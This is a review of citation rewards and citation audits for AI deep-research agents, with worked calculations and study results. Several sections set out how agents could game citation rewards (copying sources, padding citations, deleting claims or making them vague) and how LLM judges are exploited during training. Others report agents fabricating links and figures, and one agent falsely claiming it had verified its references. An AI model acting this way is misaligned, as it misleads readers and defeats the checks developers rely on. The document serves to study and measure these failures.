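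*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) departs furthest from the outcome reward because it uses no reference answer. The search results stay fixed, the agent writes only the final answer, and a separate reward model grades how well the sources together support it. The grade runs from 1 to 7 and is converted to a reward between 0 and 1. If all the pages trace back to a single original source, a truthful answer can get at most 3, which is a reward of 0.33. A higher grade means the grader made a mistake or the agent learned to present copies as independent confirmation. Without a reference to check against, the grader could still give full marks to an answer that faithfully repeats an error found in several independent sources.

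## How can an agent earn the reward without sourcing its claims well?

An agent can raise its citation reward without making the report any better for its reader. Developers have built guards against agents that copy their sources or cite too many of them. Under the published formulas, an agent could also raise its reward by deleting claims or adding sentences that need no source. The papers behind those formulas don't report any agent that learned to do either.

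### Copying the source

An agent can get full marks for a citation by copying the cited passage word for word. The judge then compares a sentence with itself, so the claim scores 1 for support and 1 for relevance, and the identifier is real. The citation is accurate, but the reader doesn't get the synthesis that a research report should provide. If the copied passage only mentions another study's finding, the citation also leads to a second-hand source.

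Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. To counter it, they change part of the rubric during training. At each step, a GPT model reads all eight rollouts for a question, including the search results, and writes new criteria. A negative criterion against copying lowers the score of the rollouts that copy. The paper doesn't report how often DR Tulu copied, and the negative criterion it demonstrates targets the unwanted Python code, not copying.

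This defence has gaps. A rule against copying would disappear if all eight rollouts copied, since the software drops criteria on which they all score the same. It also keeps at most five of the remaining criteria per question, the ones on which scores vary most. In the run where Qwen3-8B wrote the rubrics, the model was given only the final answers, not the search results, so it couldn't compare a suspicious sentence with its source.

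Agents may learn some copying by imitation. In a training example about AI in education that GPT-5 wrote for DR Tulu, a sentence in GPT-5's own words is followed by a citation tag. The text inside the tag copies a search snippet, leaving out only an abbreviation and a range of dates. An agent that learned this layout would do well on a reward that compares the tagged text with the snippet.

DR Tulu uses the same layout in an answer about how a particular gene variant causes disease. It concludes that the variant most likely has a toxic gain-of-function effect, then gives three tagged statements: a database lists the variant as pathogenic, the related disorders are inherited in a dominant pattern, and losing one working copy of the gene can affect brain development. None of these is about how this variant works. A judge could approve all three and treat the conclusion as a summary that needs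 no source, while a reader would probably take the tags as evidence for the conclusion. The agent does state that it found no laboratory tests of the variant.

### Citing too many pages

Because CaRR's judge reads all the cited pages together, an agent can improve its chances of earning the reward by citing every page it has opened. Zhang and colleagues say they cap the number of cited URLs at 20 to prevent this kind of reward hacking, but they don't report that it happened. The trained 30B agent cited only about four pages on average, so the cap probably had little effect on it. The cap would still let an agent cite 20 pages for one short answer, which is a lot for a reader to check.

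DR Tulu's reward has no such limit, so extra citations can reduce the penalty for an invented one. In the four-claim report on shift work, the invented identifier lowers the reward by 0.13. If the agent also cites 18 real but irrelevant passages for claim A, 20 of its 21 identifiers are valid, the reward is 0.63, and the invented identifier lowers the reward by only 0.02.

DR Tulu doesn't seem to have learned to add many irrelevant citations to its answers. Its final version averaged about 36 citations per answer on SQAv2, but its citation precision was high, and many irrelevant citations would have lowered it.

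A reward that counted citations without checking them would be much easier to exploit. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the output of post-trained models, which are trained further after learning to predict text, 86% of the time. Holding the number of citations fixed showed that the model was rewarding quantity.

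In the same study, asking for citations made post-trained models invent far more of them, but this didn't happen with most of the base models. The difference between the two groups was 41.5 percentage points. Naboulsi calls reward hacking a possible but unproven explanation, since the models may have been following instructions. The study didn't change any reward during training.

### Avoiding claims that need a source

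In the four-claim report, the sources support claim A fully and claim B partly, while C has no citation and D has an invented one. The table shows the results of applying DR Tulu's formula to different versions of this report. These results are calculations, not observed behaviour.

| Version of the report | Average F1 | Valid identifiers | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.417 | 2 of 3 | 0.52 |
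| Invalid identifier removed, claim D kept | 0.417 | 2 of 2 | 0.65 |
| Four sentences added that need no source | 0.708 | 2 of 3 | 0.69 |
| Claims C and D deleted | 0.833 | 2 of 2 | 0.90 |
| C and D made too vague to need a source | 0.917 | 2 of 2 | 0.95 |
| C and D given real sources that fully support them | 0.917 | 4 of 4 | 0.95 |

Removing the invalid identifier helps the reader a little, because the claim about naps no longer appears to have a source, but the claim is still unsupported.

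The four added sentences could be transitions or summaries. They don't help the reader, who still has both unsupported claims and the invented source, in a report twice as long. Yet they raise the reward more than removing the invented source does. Adding more such sentences could raise the reward to almost 0.87, but the invalid identifier would keep it from going higher.

Dr.Credit's reward discourages filler with a small term for length, and a rubric can do so with a negative criterion for repetition. DR Tulu's relevance score on SQAv2 rose from 91.0 to 98.8 during reinforcement learning, so its answers didn't fill up with irrelevant text. A summary that repeats earlier points might still count as relevant, though.

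Deleting claims C and D leaves a report that is better sourced but contains less information. This can be the right choice if the agent has looked for evidence and found none. But the formula gives the same reward to an agent that never looked, and the reader can't tell that anything is missing.

The rubric is the main thing that discourages the agent from deleting claims. With DeepRubric's weights, raising the citation reward from 0.52 to 0.90 adds 0.077 to the total. Losing one of ten equally weighted criteria lowers it by 0.05, and losing two lowers it by 0.10. Deleting the two claims raises the total if they satisfy only one criterion between them. In a long report, one claim affects the citation reward so little that the agent does better to keep any claim that earns even one extra point on a criterion. Deleting a claim that no criterion covers doesn't lower the rubric score.

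Vague wording earns even more than deletion. "One European nurse in five works nights" needs a source, but a judge might decide that "night work is common in nursing" doesn't. If the agent rewrites both claims this way, it earns 0.95, the same as it would for finding good sources for the original claims. The reader loses the facts and may not notice. Specific rubric criteria make this less attractive, since a vague sentence can't satisfy a criterion that requires the figure.

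### How often judges are wrong

All these calculations assume that the judge is right. Zhang and colleagues tested their judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, by checking its decisions on 10 rollouts by hand. They agreed with 97.7% of its 128 decisions about names and 95.1% of its 164 decisions about whether the cited pages supported a fact, so it made about eight mistakes in judging support.

The overall figure doesn't show how well the judge catches unsupported facts. If 78% of the 164 facts had support, as in the SFT agent's answers to BrowseComp questions, about 36 had none. If all eight of the judge's mistakes were approvals of unsupported facts, it missed more than a fifth of those 36. Some or all of the mistakes may instead have been rejections of supported facts, but the paper doesn't report which kind they were.

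Legal research tools provide more evidence about how well models check support, and the results are mixed:

- In *GANDR* (2026), two people labelled 148 claims without seeing the tool's verdicts. The tool caught 87.5% of the claims that they considered problematic, and 80.2% of its warnings were justified. The people worked on the project, and they saw only the claims that the tool had extracted, so its true detection rate may be lower.
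- *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a legal expert on citations in Chinese legal reports. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.
- In *L-MARS* (2025), two judges from different model families had a kappa of 0.68 on 57 claims. A separate human check of 65 claims fell below the threshold that the team had set in advance, so agreement between models doesn't guarantee agreement with people.

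*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that even when the cited legal authority is known, it is hard to check whether it supports the claim, because a source can be on the right topic without doing so.

Judges can do much worse when they have to decide whether a source exists. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 language models to sort 100 references into valid and invalid, with online search enabled. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model scored 56%, rejecting all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones. DR Tulu's lookup avoids this problem.

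### What a 5% error rate means in training

The judge's error rate is specific to the reports it was measured on. Training changes the reports the agent writes, so the error rate can change too.

Suppose an agent writes 100 unsupported claims and the judge wrongly approves five. If the five are random, the agent can't learn much from them. But suppose the judge always approves a claim when the source covers the right topic but gives a different figure. Training then rewards this kind of claim and penalizes the other 95. Later, the agent might write 20 unsupported claims of the approved kind and 20 of other kinds. The judge would now be wrong about half of the unsupported claims, although the judge had not changed.

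CaRR tests its judge on rollouts from the SFT model, before reinforcement learning. It reports no second test on rollouts from the trained agent, which had been rewarded for thousands of rollouts that the judge approved.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to score its answers against rubrics. A panel of three stronger models then judged the same answers. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as satisfied and calculated:

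$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| Training judge | Questions | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
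| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge that agreed with the panel 92% of the time still gave 15–28% of its new credits to answers that the whole panel rejected. Part of this is probably ordinary error. If a judge is inconsistent on a criterion, a change from "no" to "yes" counts as a new credit, so mistakes are more common among new credits than among all its decisions. With the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's score rose together, but with the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off, which is much better evidence of hacking.

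The reward in this experiment had no citation term, so the percentages don't carry over to citation rewards. The kinds of mistake probably do. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify more than 53,000 wrong credits, and the mix was much the same for both judges. Three of the most common mistakes have close parallels in citation checking:

- **Accepting part of a claim (33% of cases).** The criterion asked for two things and the judge was satisfied with one. In the report on shift work, this would mean giving claim B full support although its source doesn't say "twice as often".
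- **Accepting the right topic (21%).** The judge checked only that the answer was about the right subject. A citation to any paper on tired nurses could pass this way.
- **Filling in what isn't there (18%).** The judge inferred a statement that the answer never made. A judge could do the same with the two unsupported claims in the DR Tulu answer on corporate social responsibility.

A better judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Models that graded the answers without a rubric ranked those of the original, untrained model above those of the model trained with the strong judge. The trained model covered more points, but its answers were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The fall in DR Tulu's citation recall late in training may have had a similar cause.

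Two other studies offer ways to catch this during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one, and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. Developers could make the same comparison for individual citations. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give the judge known biases so they can see when a model begins to exploit them. Developers who train with an ordinary judge don't know its biases in advance.

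### High training rewards and lower outside scores

Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training rewards did not always do best on outside benchmarks. The clearest case was a run that started reinforcement learning from Qwen3-8B without SFT. It made many more tool calls and earned a higher training reward than the run that started after SFT, but its benchmark scores were much lower.

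They suggest several causes. The benchmarks use different judges and different rubrics, some written by experts. The agent may also have learned what its training judge prefers. The starting model may matter too. If all the answers in a group are poor, the judge may rank them by features that have little to do with quality. For example, if all eight reports are badly sourced, the best score could go to the one that merely looks best sourced.

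The mismatch was smaller between runs that began from the same model, where a higher training reward usually came with better benchmark scores. DR Tulu's citation gains also carried over to SQAv2's judge.

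## How often do deep-research agents cite pages that do not exist?

A program can check whether a cited page exists without using an LLM judge. In April 2026, the developers of urlhealth, a free link-checking tool, published a study of about 221,000 links from commercial models and agents. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the links did not open, including 3–13% that the study classed as fabricated. The rest of the failed links led to pages that once existed but have since disappeared (link rot).

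Later counts for other systems were about 2% or less. The systems differ, but part of the gap probably comes from how the urlhealth developers collected links and how they distinguished invented pages from ones that had disappeared.

### Two collections of links

One set of links came from DeepResearch Bench, the benchmark of 100 research tasks. Its team had already collected reports from 23 systems, so the urlhealth developers didn't run the agents themselves. They extracted the web addresses from the text of the reports and kept 53,090 links from ten models and agents made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

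The method's developers left out the other 13 systems for lack of usable data. Three of these, including ByteDance's Doubao deep-research agent and a research assistant from Nvidia, had produced only links that the method classed as fabricated. The developers took this as a sign that the systems had not really searched the web. The 3–13% range therefore excludes the most extreme results.

The other set came from ExpertQA, a collection of 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 answered them using their providers' own web search, producing 168,021 links. The developers took these links from the parts of each provider's response that list the sources its search tool returned or used, not from the text of the answers. A model can't invent an address that its search tool supplied, so ExpertQA is a weaker test of fabrication than the reports.

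### How one address gets its label

Suppose an agent's report on shift work links to a page about nurses' sleep on an Oslo hospital's website. PyPI's *urlhealth* page, on the public index of Python software, lists the steps that the tool would follow:

1. It asks the server for the page's status without downloading the page. If the server refuses this kind of request, the tool requests the page itself.
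2. If the server replies with code 200 ("OK"), the link is live.
3. If the reply is 404 ("not found"), the tool looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. With a copy, the link is dead. Without one, it is "likely hallucinated".
4. After any other reply, or none, the link is unknown.

The label depends on the page's history, and the tool can get it wrong:

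| What happened | Server's reply | Saved copy | Label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invented the address | 404 | no | likely hallucinated | yes |
| The hospital deleted the page after the Archive saved it | 404 | yes | dead | yes |
| The hospital deleted the page and the Archive never saved it | 404 | no | likely hallucinated | no |
| The page exists, but the site blocks automated visitors | 403 | not checked | unknown | undecided |
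| The agent invented the address, but the site redirects bad addresses to its home page | 200 | not checked | live | no |

For their main results, the developers counted every error reply except 403 ("forbidden") as a link that didn't open, and looked up each of those links in the archive. Under that rule, a brief server fault could make a real page without a saved copy look fabricated. The released tool looks up only links that return a 404, so it misses some dead links but wrongly flags fewer real ones as fabricated.

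### Agents compared with ordinary search

The ExpertQA results cover the three search-enabled models:

| Model | Links per question (estimated) | Links that did not open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39 | 8.5% |

The links per question are estimates, worked out from the published number and share of each model's links that went to Reddit.

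None of the three had more than 9.4% of its links fail, so the highest rates in both ranges, 13% fabricated and 18% not opening, must come from the DeepResearch Bench systems. This fits the developers' conclusion that deep-research agents cite far more links per question than search-enabled models do and fabricate a larger share of them.

The difference doesn't seem to come from the number of links alone. GPT-5.1 had more links per question than Claude but a slightly lower failure rate. The developers also conclude that the way a system retrieves pages matters more than how much it cites. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four newer models the same 1,000 prompts and checked the links that three of them cited:

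| Model | Links per answer with a search | Links classed as fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.2 | 1.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | 5.7 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.3 | 3.8 | 0.2% |

Claude cited the most links and had the highest rate of nonexistent pages, but Grok cited more links than GPT-5.3 and had a slightly lower rate. Three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Even at a constant fabrication rate, a report with more links will contain more fabricated ones. At the rates in the urlhealth study, a report with 100 links would contain 3 to 13.

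Requiring citations may increase invented references more than citing many sources does. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found that stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while models given unconstrained prompts more often made unsupported claims. This agrees with Naboulsi's finding that post-trained models invent far more citations when asked for them.

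### Differences between subjects

The developers published failure rates by field for ExpertQA. These are the percentages of links that did not open in some of the fields at either end of the list:

| Field | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.1 | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.3 | 10.2 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| Classical studies | 7.1 | 7.6 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| Healthcare and medicine | 17.4 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10.8 |
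| Psychology | 14.7 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Engineering and technology | 6.0 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Business | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

The ranking of fields depends heavily on the model. Medicine is Claude's worst field in the published list, but GPT-5.1 did about as well there as in engineering. GPT-5.1 has the most weight in the overall column because it produced about half of all the links.

These percentages include both fabricated links and link rot, and the developers explain the medical figure mostly by rot. Medical pages change when clinical guidelines do, and healthcare organisations often rebuild their websites. Since the ExpertQA links came from the search tools, rot is probably the main cause in the other fields too.

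### When a real page looks invented

Link rot is common. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that a quarter of web pages from 2013–2023 were no longer accessible. The urlhealth method can recognise such a page only if the Wayback Machine saved it before it disappeared.

Amani and colleagues provide a way to estimate how often the archive misses real pages. They collected conversations that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek had donated, and sorted the cited links by much the same method. They also recorded whether each link had appeared in the search results. For ChatGPT, the figures were:

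| Origin of the link | Links cited | Missing, with a saved copy | Missing, with no saved copy ("hallucinated") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 159,580 | 2,566 (1.6%) | 3,190 (2.0%) |
| Not in the search results | 8,930 | 68 (0.8%) | 87 (1.0%) |

About 97% of the links labelled as hallucinated had appeared in ChatGPT's search results. Amani and colleagues conclude that hallucinations occur among both kinds of link. A simpler explanation is that most of these pages were real when ChatGPT found them and later disappeared without leaving a copy. The conversations date back to 2023, so some pages had years to disappear.

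On that reading, the archive held copies of only 45% of the lost pages. If the same share applied to the urlhealth study, a system with no invented links and 5% link rot would appear to fabricate almost 3% of its links, which is the bottom of the published range. Link rot could also inflate the higher figures, but it can't easily explain all of them. For some systems, none of the failed links had a saved copy. If those failures were ordinary rot, the archive should have held some of the pages.

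The developers describe their rates as lower bounds because they excluded links they couldn't classify. When they opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 32% worked, 57% led to paywalls or other blocks on working sites, and 11% were dead. So they undercounted links that don't open, but they may not have undercounted fabrication, because real pages that the archive never saved raise the fabrication rate.

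The Archive's gaps are also growing. According to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, 241 news sites in nine countries disallow at least one of the Archive's crawlers, the programs that save pages. The New York Times began a "hard block" in late 2025. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), The Guardian allows the crawler but keeps its articles out of the Archive's API, the interface other programs use. The urlhealth tool relies on such an interface, so it would probably label a deleted Guardian article as likely hallucinated even if the Archive had a copy.

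Reddit barred the Wayback Machine in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and it also limits how many requests a program can send. This affects the measured failure rate for GPT-5.1, because 18% of its ExpertQA links went to Reddit. Many of them failed in bulk checks but opened when tried one at a time, so the developers counted all Reddit links as live. Excluding Reddit links would raise GPT-5.1's failure rate from 8.5% to 10.4%, and counting them all as failures would raise it to 26.7%.

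### Lower rates elsewhere

In the donated conversations, the share of links classed as fabricated was about 2% for ChatGPT and DeepSeek, 1% for Claude and 0.3% for Grok. These were ordinary chats with web search, so the results don't contradict the higher rates for deep-research agents. But they suggest that search-enabled models don't typically fabricate several percent of their links, especially since some of the links classed as fabricated were probably real.

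Agents that work with specialised databases also seem to invent few sources. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave agents ten tools for searching biomedical databases and found that only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations did not lead to a real record. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, says dedicated academic search tools almost never invent a reference.

None of these counts replicates the urlhealth study on the same deep-research agents. A direct replication would need to check links soon after the agent writes them and record which ones the agent's tools had returned. A person could then check any link that did not come from a tool, so the result would not depend on the archive alone.

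Link checks also miss references that have no link. *CiteCheck* (2026) checks these by searching scholarly databases for the cited publication and comparing its details with the reference. It separates references that match a real paper from those that describe a real paper with some details wrong.

### Letting the model check its own links

In the second half of the study, the developers gave urlhealth to the three ExpertQA models as a tool. A model could submit the links it planned to cite, read the labels, replace or drop the bad ones, and check again before giving its final answer. The developers compared the models on 435 questions:

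| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links proposed per question | 18.4 | 9.7 | 11.1 |
| Live | 79.3% | 88.9% | 78.0% |
| Dead, with a saved copy | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Likely hallucinated | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Unknown | 20.2% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Average number of rounds | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The developers report that the share of links that didn't open fell by a factor of 6 to 79, to under 1% for each model. Claude took the most rounds of checking, mainly because it had more links. Gemini's setup allowed only one round after the search.

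The tool probably doesn't account for the whole reduction. GPT-5.1 had about 39 links per question in the original ExpertQA results but proposed only 11 with the tool, which suggests the original count included many search results the model would never have cited. The failure rate was also low among all the links the models proposed, at 0.5% for Claude, 0.7% for Gemini and 2.4% for GPT-5.1. A fairer test would compare the links in the final answers with and without the tool.

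Some of the unknown links are dead too. In the browser check, 8.5% of Claude's unknown links, 13.5% of Gemini's and 11% of GPT-5.1's were dead. If the same shares applied here, another 1.4 to 2.2% of each model's links would be dead.

A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, gained much less. It called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds. At the end, 7.5% of the links in its answers still failed, compared with 0.6% for GPT-5.1.

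### Checking while writing and rewarding in training

A citation reward changes how a model tends to cite, but it doesn't check the links in any particular answer after training. A tool can check each link before the reader sees it, and it works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. But the checks make every answer slower, and they help only if the model acts on the results, which GPT-5-nano did not do.

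Software can also prevent invented links without relying on the model's judgement. The urlhealth developers suggest letting an agent cite only addresses it has visited, which needs no archive. This resembles the identifier lookup in DR Tulu's reward, but it would block an invented source instead of lowering the score for it. Cited pages could still disappear later.

Developers could also use the tool's labels as a training reward, but an agent could earn that reward by linking to a site's home page, which nearly always opens, instead of the page with the evidence. A model that uses the tool while writing could pass its check the same way. The correction experiment measured whether links worked but did not check whether the replacements supported the claims.

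Jeong describes a citation that would pass any check of whether the cited page exists. An agent wrote that the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine had stayed at about 91%, which is roughly correct, and cited a PubMed number. The number belongs to a real paper about eye disease that never mentions a vaccine.

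## How often do the cited pages fail to support the claims?

In five audits from June 2025 to May 2026, researchers used LLM judges to compare agents' claims with the pages cited for them. In most of the results for commercial deep-research agents, between 10% and 50% of citations were unsupported, but the highest figure was 95%. The agents differ in quality, and the audits count in different ways.

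### Working links and unsupported facts

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 language models inside the same research agent, which had web search and instructions on how to cite. They took the questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp.

A program splits each report into sentences and pairs each sentence with its links. A link at the end of a passage also applies to the sentences before it that have no link of their own. Each pair then goes through three tests:

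1. The address has to return a readable page.
2. An LLM judge decides whether the page is about the same topic as the claim.
3. The judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the claim with the page. The claim fails if the page contradicts them or doesn't contain them, or if the judge is uncertain.

A link to a real page on the right topic that lacks the claimed figure passes the first two tests and fails the third.

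These are the percentages of citations that passed each test for eight of the 14 models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
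| OSS-120B (open-weight) | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

All 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored above 94% for links and above 80% for relevance, but only 39–77% for facts. A working link to a page on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

The three open-weight models scored 24–51% for facts, and most of their attempts didn't produce a report with citations. Pixtral Large produced one in 17% of attempts, so its 51.4% score for facts is based on very few reports.

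Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but every success rate in their main table is a multiple of one-thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, so each model probably answered only about 30 questions.

Onweller and colleagues also conclude that models that cite more are less accurate. GPT-5 Mini produced the most cited claims, 1,272, and had the lowest accuracy of the 11 closed models. But the pattern is loose, since GPT-5.2 scored higher for facts than Claude Opus 4.6 even though OpenAI's models as a group cited more than Anthropic's.

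### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues then limited two of the models to different numbers of tool calls. The table gives the percentage of citations whose facts the page supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

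Their reported average drop of about 42% is in percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 61.9 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22.1, an average of 42.0. Relative to their starting accuracy, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Claude lost 28%, an average of 53%. The two models differ so much that neither average describes either of them well.

More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls, and it lost another 20 points between 100 and 150. Claude declined more evenly and lost less than a point over that last step. The scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so both models kept finding suitable pages but got worse at reporting what was on them.

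Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload. A model that has read many pages has to combine more passages and is more likely to cite one page for a fact that came from another.

The passage rule could account for some of the drop. An agent that searches more probably writes a longer report. If it also puts one link after every four sentences instead of every two, the program will require each page to support twice as many sentences, and the score would fall even if the agent read its pages just as carefully. The paper doesn't give the number of sentences per link at each depth, which would show how much this matters.

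The starting scores may also be based on very few citations, since an agent limited to two calls has little to cite. A score of 78.6% could be 11 supported claims out of 14, and 80% could be 4 out of 5. Results for the same model also vary between experiments. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% for facts, below its score at every depth in the table above.

Even if the drop is real, that doesn't mean agents should stop after two calls, because these tests measure whether the cited pages support the claims, not how much of the question the report covers.

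### The same products in four audits

Onweller and colleagues tested models in an agent of their own. Four other audits tested finished products, and three of the products appear in more than one. The table gives the percentage of citations, or of cited statements, that the judge accepted:

| Audit | Date | OpenAI | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | published June 2025 | 78.0 | 81.4 | 90.2 |
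| ReportBench | reports from July 2025 | 78.9 | 72.9 | not tested |
| DeepTRACE | reports from August 2025 | 79.1 | 50.3 | 58.0 |
| FINDER | published December 2025 | 66.0 | 57.1 | 5.3 |

OpenAI's agent scored 78–79% in three of the four. Perplexity's agent came first on DeepResearch Bench and last on FINDER, even though FINDER uses the same citation measure.

That measure comes from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Flash lists every statement in a report with the link cited for it, keeping only one when several make the same point with the same link. A program fetches the text of each linked page, and the judge decides whether it contains enough evidence for the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statement-link pairs that the judge finds supported.

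The four deep-research agents in the comparison scored between 78% and 90% on citation accuracy. Ordinary models with search tools had both the highest score, 94.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lowest, 39.4% for one of Perplexity's Sonar models. Claude averaged about 10 supported citations per report and Gemini's agent averaged 111, so a system can score well on accuracy by citing sparingly.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes FINDER, a benchmark from the OPPO team that built O-Researcher. Seven experts rewrote the 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks as longer requests, with explicit instructions about length, scope and format, and added 419 checklist items. The team says the citation scores are probably lower because the tasks are harder.

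That explanation can't easily cover Perplexity's fall from 90% to 5%. By the same estimate as for O-Researcher, Perplexity's agent made about 35 citations per report on DeepResearch Bench (31.26 / 0.9024) and about 560 on FINDER (29.31 / 0.0525). The number of supported citations was almost the same, so if both scores are right, the agent added more than 500 unsupported citations per report on FINDER. A fault in extracting the citations or fetching the pages seems at least as likely, so the 5% is a weak basis for judging the agent. The same estimate gives more believable totals on FINDER for OpenAI (about 116) and Gemini (about 85).

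### Survey papers as test questions

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) uses questions that experts have already answered at length. The team collected 678 published survey papers and had a language model write requests for which the surveys would be ideal answers. They kept 100 requests. Each has a cut-off date, and the agent may not cite the original survey, because some models had found the survey and used it.

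In July 2025, the researchers collected reports from OpenAI's and Google's agents through the products' websites. They also tested four ordinary models with a search tool and a page reader, limited to five tool calls per report. GPT-4o judged the citations. It picked out the statements with links, looked for the closest passage in each cited page, and compared that passage with the statement.

The ordinary models ranged from 31.4% for OpenAI's o3 to 73.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, which did slightly better than Google's agent.

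The audit also had two Gemini models with web access judge each uncited statement three times, and the majority of the six votes decided the result. The models accepted 95.8% of the uncited statements in OpenAI's reports and 92.2% of those in Google's, more than the share of cited statements that matched their sources. However, a statement can be true even if the cited page doesn't contain it, so a 79% match rate does not mean that 21% of the cited statements are false.

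Li, Zeng and colleagues also compared the agents' references with those in the original surveys. Of the references in OpenAI's reports, 38.5% also appeared in the survey, compared with 14.5% for Google's. The agents found only 3–4% of the surveys' references, but this is a poor measure of how well they searched, because the surveys averaged 153 references and OpenAI's reports about 10. Even if every reference in an OpenAI report had also appeared in the survey, the report would have covered less than 7% of the survey's references.

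### A wrong author, an invented link and a made-up return

Li, Zeng and colleagues examined some of the failures by hand. One report by OpenAI's agent credits "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" with a way of training models to write database queries, in which a query earns 1 if it returns the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The linked paper does describe a reward scheme for this task, but Kulkarni isn't one of its authors. Kulkarni had published a different paper on the subject, which the report didn't cite. The ByteDance team suspects that the name came from the model's training data.

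This misattributed citation could pass a lenient judge like DeepRubric's, because the page backs everything in the sentence except the name.

In the other example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, running with the search tools, fabricated a citation. It wrote that an image-processing system had accurately counted the passengers on a bus, and linked to a page on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers. The link had a plausible title and a long identification number, but the page doesn't exist. Since there was no text to compare, the audit recorded a mismatch, as it would for a real page that lacks the evidence.

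The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes two cases from OPPO's study. In one, an agent reported that an investment fund had earned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years, although figures that specific aren't public. In the other, an agent listed 24 references and stated that it had verified every one, but several links were dead and others led to review articles instead of the original research.

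OPPO's team classed cases like these as strategic content fabrication, meaning professional-looking content without factual support. This was the most common of 14 types of failure, making up 19% of the failures the team recorded, not of all the claims the agents made.

### Accurate citations in poorly supported reports

Citation accuracy does not count claims that have no citation, so *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses eight measures. Three concern the text of the answer: whether it is one-sided, whether it is both one-sided and overconfident, and how much of it is relevant to the question. Three concern the sources: how many the answer never cites, how many it needs, and how many relevant statements none of them supports. The last two are citation accuracy and citation thoroughness.

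To calculate the citation measures, GPT-5 splits the answer into statements, and the software fills in two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid records which sources each statement cites. The other records which sources the judge thinks support each statement, whether or not the agent cited them.

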